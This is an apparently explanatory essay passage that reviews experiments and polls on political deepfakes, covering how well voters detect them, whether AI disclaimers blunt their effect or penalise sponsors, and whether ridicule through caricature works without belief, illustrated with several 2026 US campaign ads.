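Some experiments have found that deepfakes hurt the politicians they depict. Tom Dobber and colleagues (2021) showed Dutch participants a fake video of a Christian Democratic politician joking about the crucifixion. Those who saw it thought less of him, but not less of his party. The experiment had only 278 participants, and the control group heard no such joke. It shows that a fabricated remark can hurt a politician, but not that a fake video hurts him more than a false newspaper quotation would.

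Laboratory experiments could also understate an ad's effect, because participants usually see a clip once, whereas a television campaign may show the same viewer an ad a dozen times. They could overstate it because participants are paid to watch, while a viewer at home can leave the room, and because researchers typically question them minutes later, long before the effect has had time to fade.

### Recognising a fake

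People are poor at detecting deepfakes from the images alone. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that participants were right about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For video alone, the figure was 57 percent. Most of the tests used technology that is now several years old, so viewers probably do no better with the fakes of 2026. Participants also knew they were looking for fakes, unlike people who see a campaign ad while watching football.

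Familiarity with a speaker helps people recognize fabricated speeches. Matthew Groh and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 2,215 participants, using real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Participants judged more accurately when they had sound and picture than when they had only a transcript, and they relied more on how the words were spoken than on the words themselves. A crude script may therefore not give a deepfake away. The lines in Collins's video might have warned some viewers, but a convincing voice could have reassured others. Deepfakes of candidates like Bichler are probably harder to recognize, because few voters know their real voice and manner.

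Many viewers are also unsure whether to believe a deepfake. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. About 16 percent believed it, 51 percent did not, and 33 percent could not decide. The uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less afterward. A fake can therefore do some harm without convincing anyone, though the harm is to news in general rather than to Obama.

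Voters can also come to doubt real footage. In their second experiment, Barari and colleagues asked people to sort real clips from fake ones. Party loyalty had little to do with how well people spotted the fakes, but it strongly affected whether they accepted the real clips. They tended to reject those that made their own side look bad. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) found in two survey experiments that warning voters about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve genuine political videos, but no better at identifying fakes. Ossoff had good reason to warn voters about the salon pictures, but warnings like his may make it easier for any politician to dismiss an embarrassing recording.

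### What a disclaimer changes

A disclaimer is supposed to tell viewers not to treat the pictures as evidence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, that tested whether people can follow that advice. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some first read a warning that the video was fake. Most participants still relied on the confession when answering questions about the person's guilt, including many who said they believed the warning.

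Like the video in the experiment, the fabricated Ossoff speech and Blakeman's video of Hochul are confessions. But the participants had little other information, while voters know a good deal about a governor. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that the way they framed the task may have encouraged people to use the video. Even so, their results are a reason to doubt that a label shown before a video cancels the video's effect.

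Labeling a written argument as AI-generated may not change how persuasive it is. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants were told that an AI model had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved support for a policy by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly all of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much participants changed their minds.

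That makes sense, because a policy argument is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. A picture of Ossoff having a manicure is evidence only if the manicure took place, so a label would probably matter more there. By contrast, Lee's narrator mostly made assertions about Bichler that viewers could accept or reject without trusting the pictures.

Some evidence suggests that labels make viewers doubt the whole ad. FiftyPlusOne describes a study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants that added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. Viewers paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers, but trusted them less and were less receptive to the message. FiftyPlusOne gives no sample or effect size, so the finding is hard to weigh. If the finding holds for Lee's ad, his label would have made viewers more suspicious of the claim about the American Friends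 Service Committee.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found a similar penalty in an experiment with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants thought headlines labelled "AI-generated" were less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a human. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. The findings support the free speech objection that a mandatory notice can make an honest ad seem dishonest.

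An AI label may also hurt the candidate who runs the ad. In 2024 Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues showed about 1,000 people ads for fictional candidates, some with disclaimers based on state laws. Viewers thought less of a candidate who had run an attack ad with an AI label, but the label did little to help the candidate under attack. Real campaigns that expect the same result have a reason to leave labels off wherever the law allows.

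### Voters' dislike of AI and its limits

Americans have a low opinion of AI in politics. In a March 2026 Marist poll, cited by FiftyPlusOne, 85 percent expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. Views of AI in general are also more negative than positive. In a May poll by Siena and The New York Times, 16 percent of registered voters called AI mostly good, 35 percent mostly bad, and 45 percent neither. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, only 10 percent said AI was having a positive effect on society.

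The political consultants who make campaign ads have doubts too. In a survey that FiftyPlusOne also cites, 65 percent of consultants put deepfakes among their three main worries about AI in campaigns. Only 20 percent of Republican consultants and 11 percent of Democratic ones thought it ethical to make an entire ad with AI without disclosing it. With disclosure, those figures rose to 68 and 56 percent. Most sponsors of AI-edited ads did not disclose their use of AI, a practice most consultants in both parties say they object to.

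In 2024, Andreas Jungherr, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke studied reactions to the use of AI in campaigns through a survey and two experiments with a total of 7,635 American participants. People disliked most uses, especially deceptive ones. Reading about a party's deceptive use of AI made them more willing to support a halt to AI development, but it did not substantially lower their opinion of that party.

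This seems to conflict with the penalty that Brennen and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that the candidates in that study were fictional, so viewers had no other reason to like or dislike them. Jungherr and colleagues asked about real parties, and a Republican who disapproves of deepfakes has many other reasons to remain a Republican, and may also think the other side does the same or worse.

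The wording of polls accounts for some of the gap. A question about misinformation can lead people to think about its effect on others, whom they generally consider more gullible than themselves. The phrase "AI-generated political content" also brings to mind a malicious forgery, but the same respondent might laugh at an ad showing Blakeman dunking a basketball. In addition, viewers who don't notice that an ad uses AI can't hold it against the sponsor.

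A small penalty could still matter in a close race if the benefit is even smaller. FiftyPlusOne argues that AI-edited ads may backfire for this reason, and suggests that their real audience is online influencers who already support the candidate. It gives the example of Spencer Pratt, whose run for mayor of Los Angeles drew national attention partly through AI videos made by his fans. Such attention can attract donors and followers, but most of them cannot vote in the city. This theory about the ads' audience fits Blakeman's social media posts better than the Senate Leadership Fund's television ads.

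### Does ridicule need belief?

Nearly all of these experiments concern fakes that people might take for real. They apply directly to the Ossoff speech and fairly well to the salon pictures. But nobody could mistake Bichler's impossible pose for a recording, so low detection rates are irrelevant to it, and viewers learn nothing new from a disclaimer.

A caricature could still affect opinion by making a candidate seem absurd. The best-known evidence concerns Tina Fey's 2008 impersonation of Sarah Palin on *Saturday Night Live*, which no viewer mistook for Palin herself. Jody Baumgartner, Jonathan Morris and Natasha Walth (2012) surveyed young adults during that campaign and found that those who had seen Fey's version of the vice-presidential debate became more critical of Palin's selection than those who had watched the debate in other ways. But the participants chose what to watch, and people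 who sought out a sketch mocking Palin may already have been turning against her.

Palin was also famous by then, whereas some voters may have seen Bichler for the first time in Lee's ad. Ridicule might do more damage when people have no settled opinion of its target. It might equally backfire by making Bichler known and giving her a grievance that local reporters wanted to cover. Some people complained to WHQR that the ad was unfair, which was not the reaction Lee had hoped for.

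The other possible benefit is attention, which also does not depend on deception. A viewer who looks up because of the contorted figure then hears that groups hostile to the police support Bichler. In that case, the caricature itself persuades nobody, but it draws attention to a claim that is probably false.

Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing some people Lee's ad as it aired and others the same narration over an ordinary photograph of Bichler, with and without the AI label. A week later, they would ask everyone what they remembered about her supporters and whether they would vote for her. If the people who saw the AI version remembered the police claim better, the pose would have made the claim more memorable without convincing anyone that the image was real.
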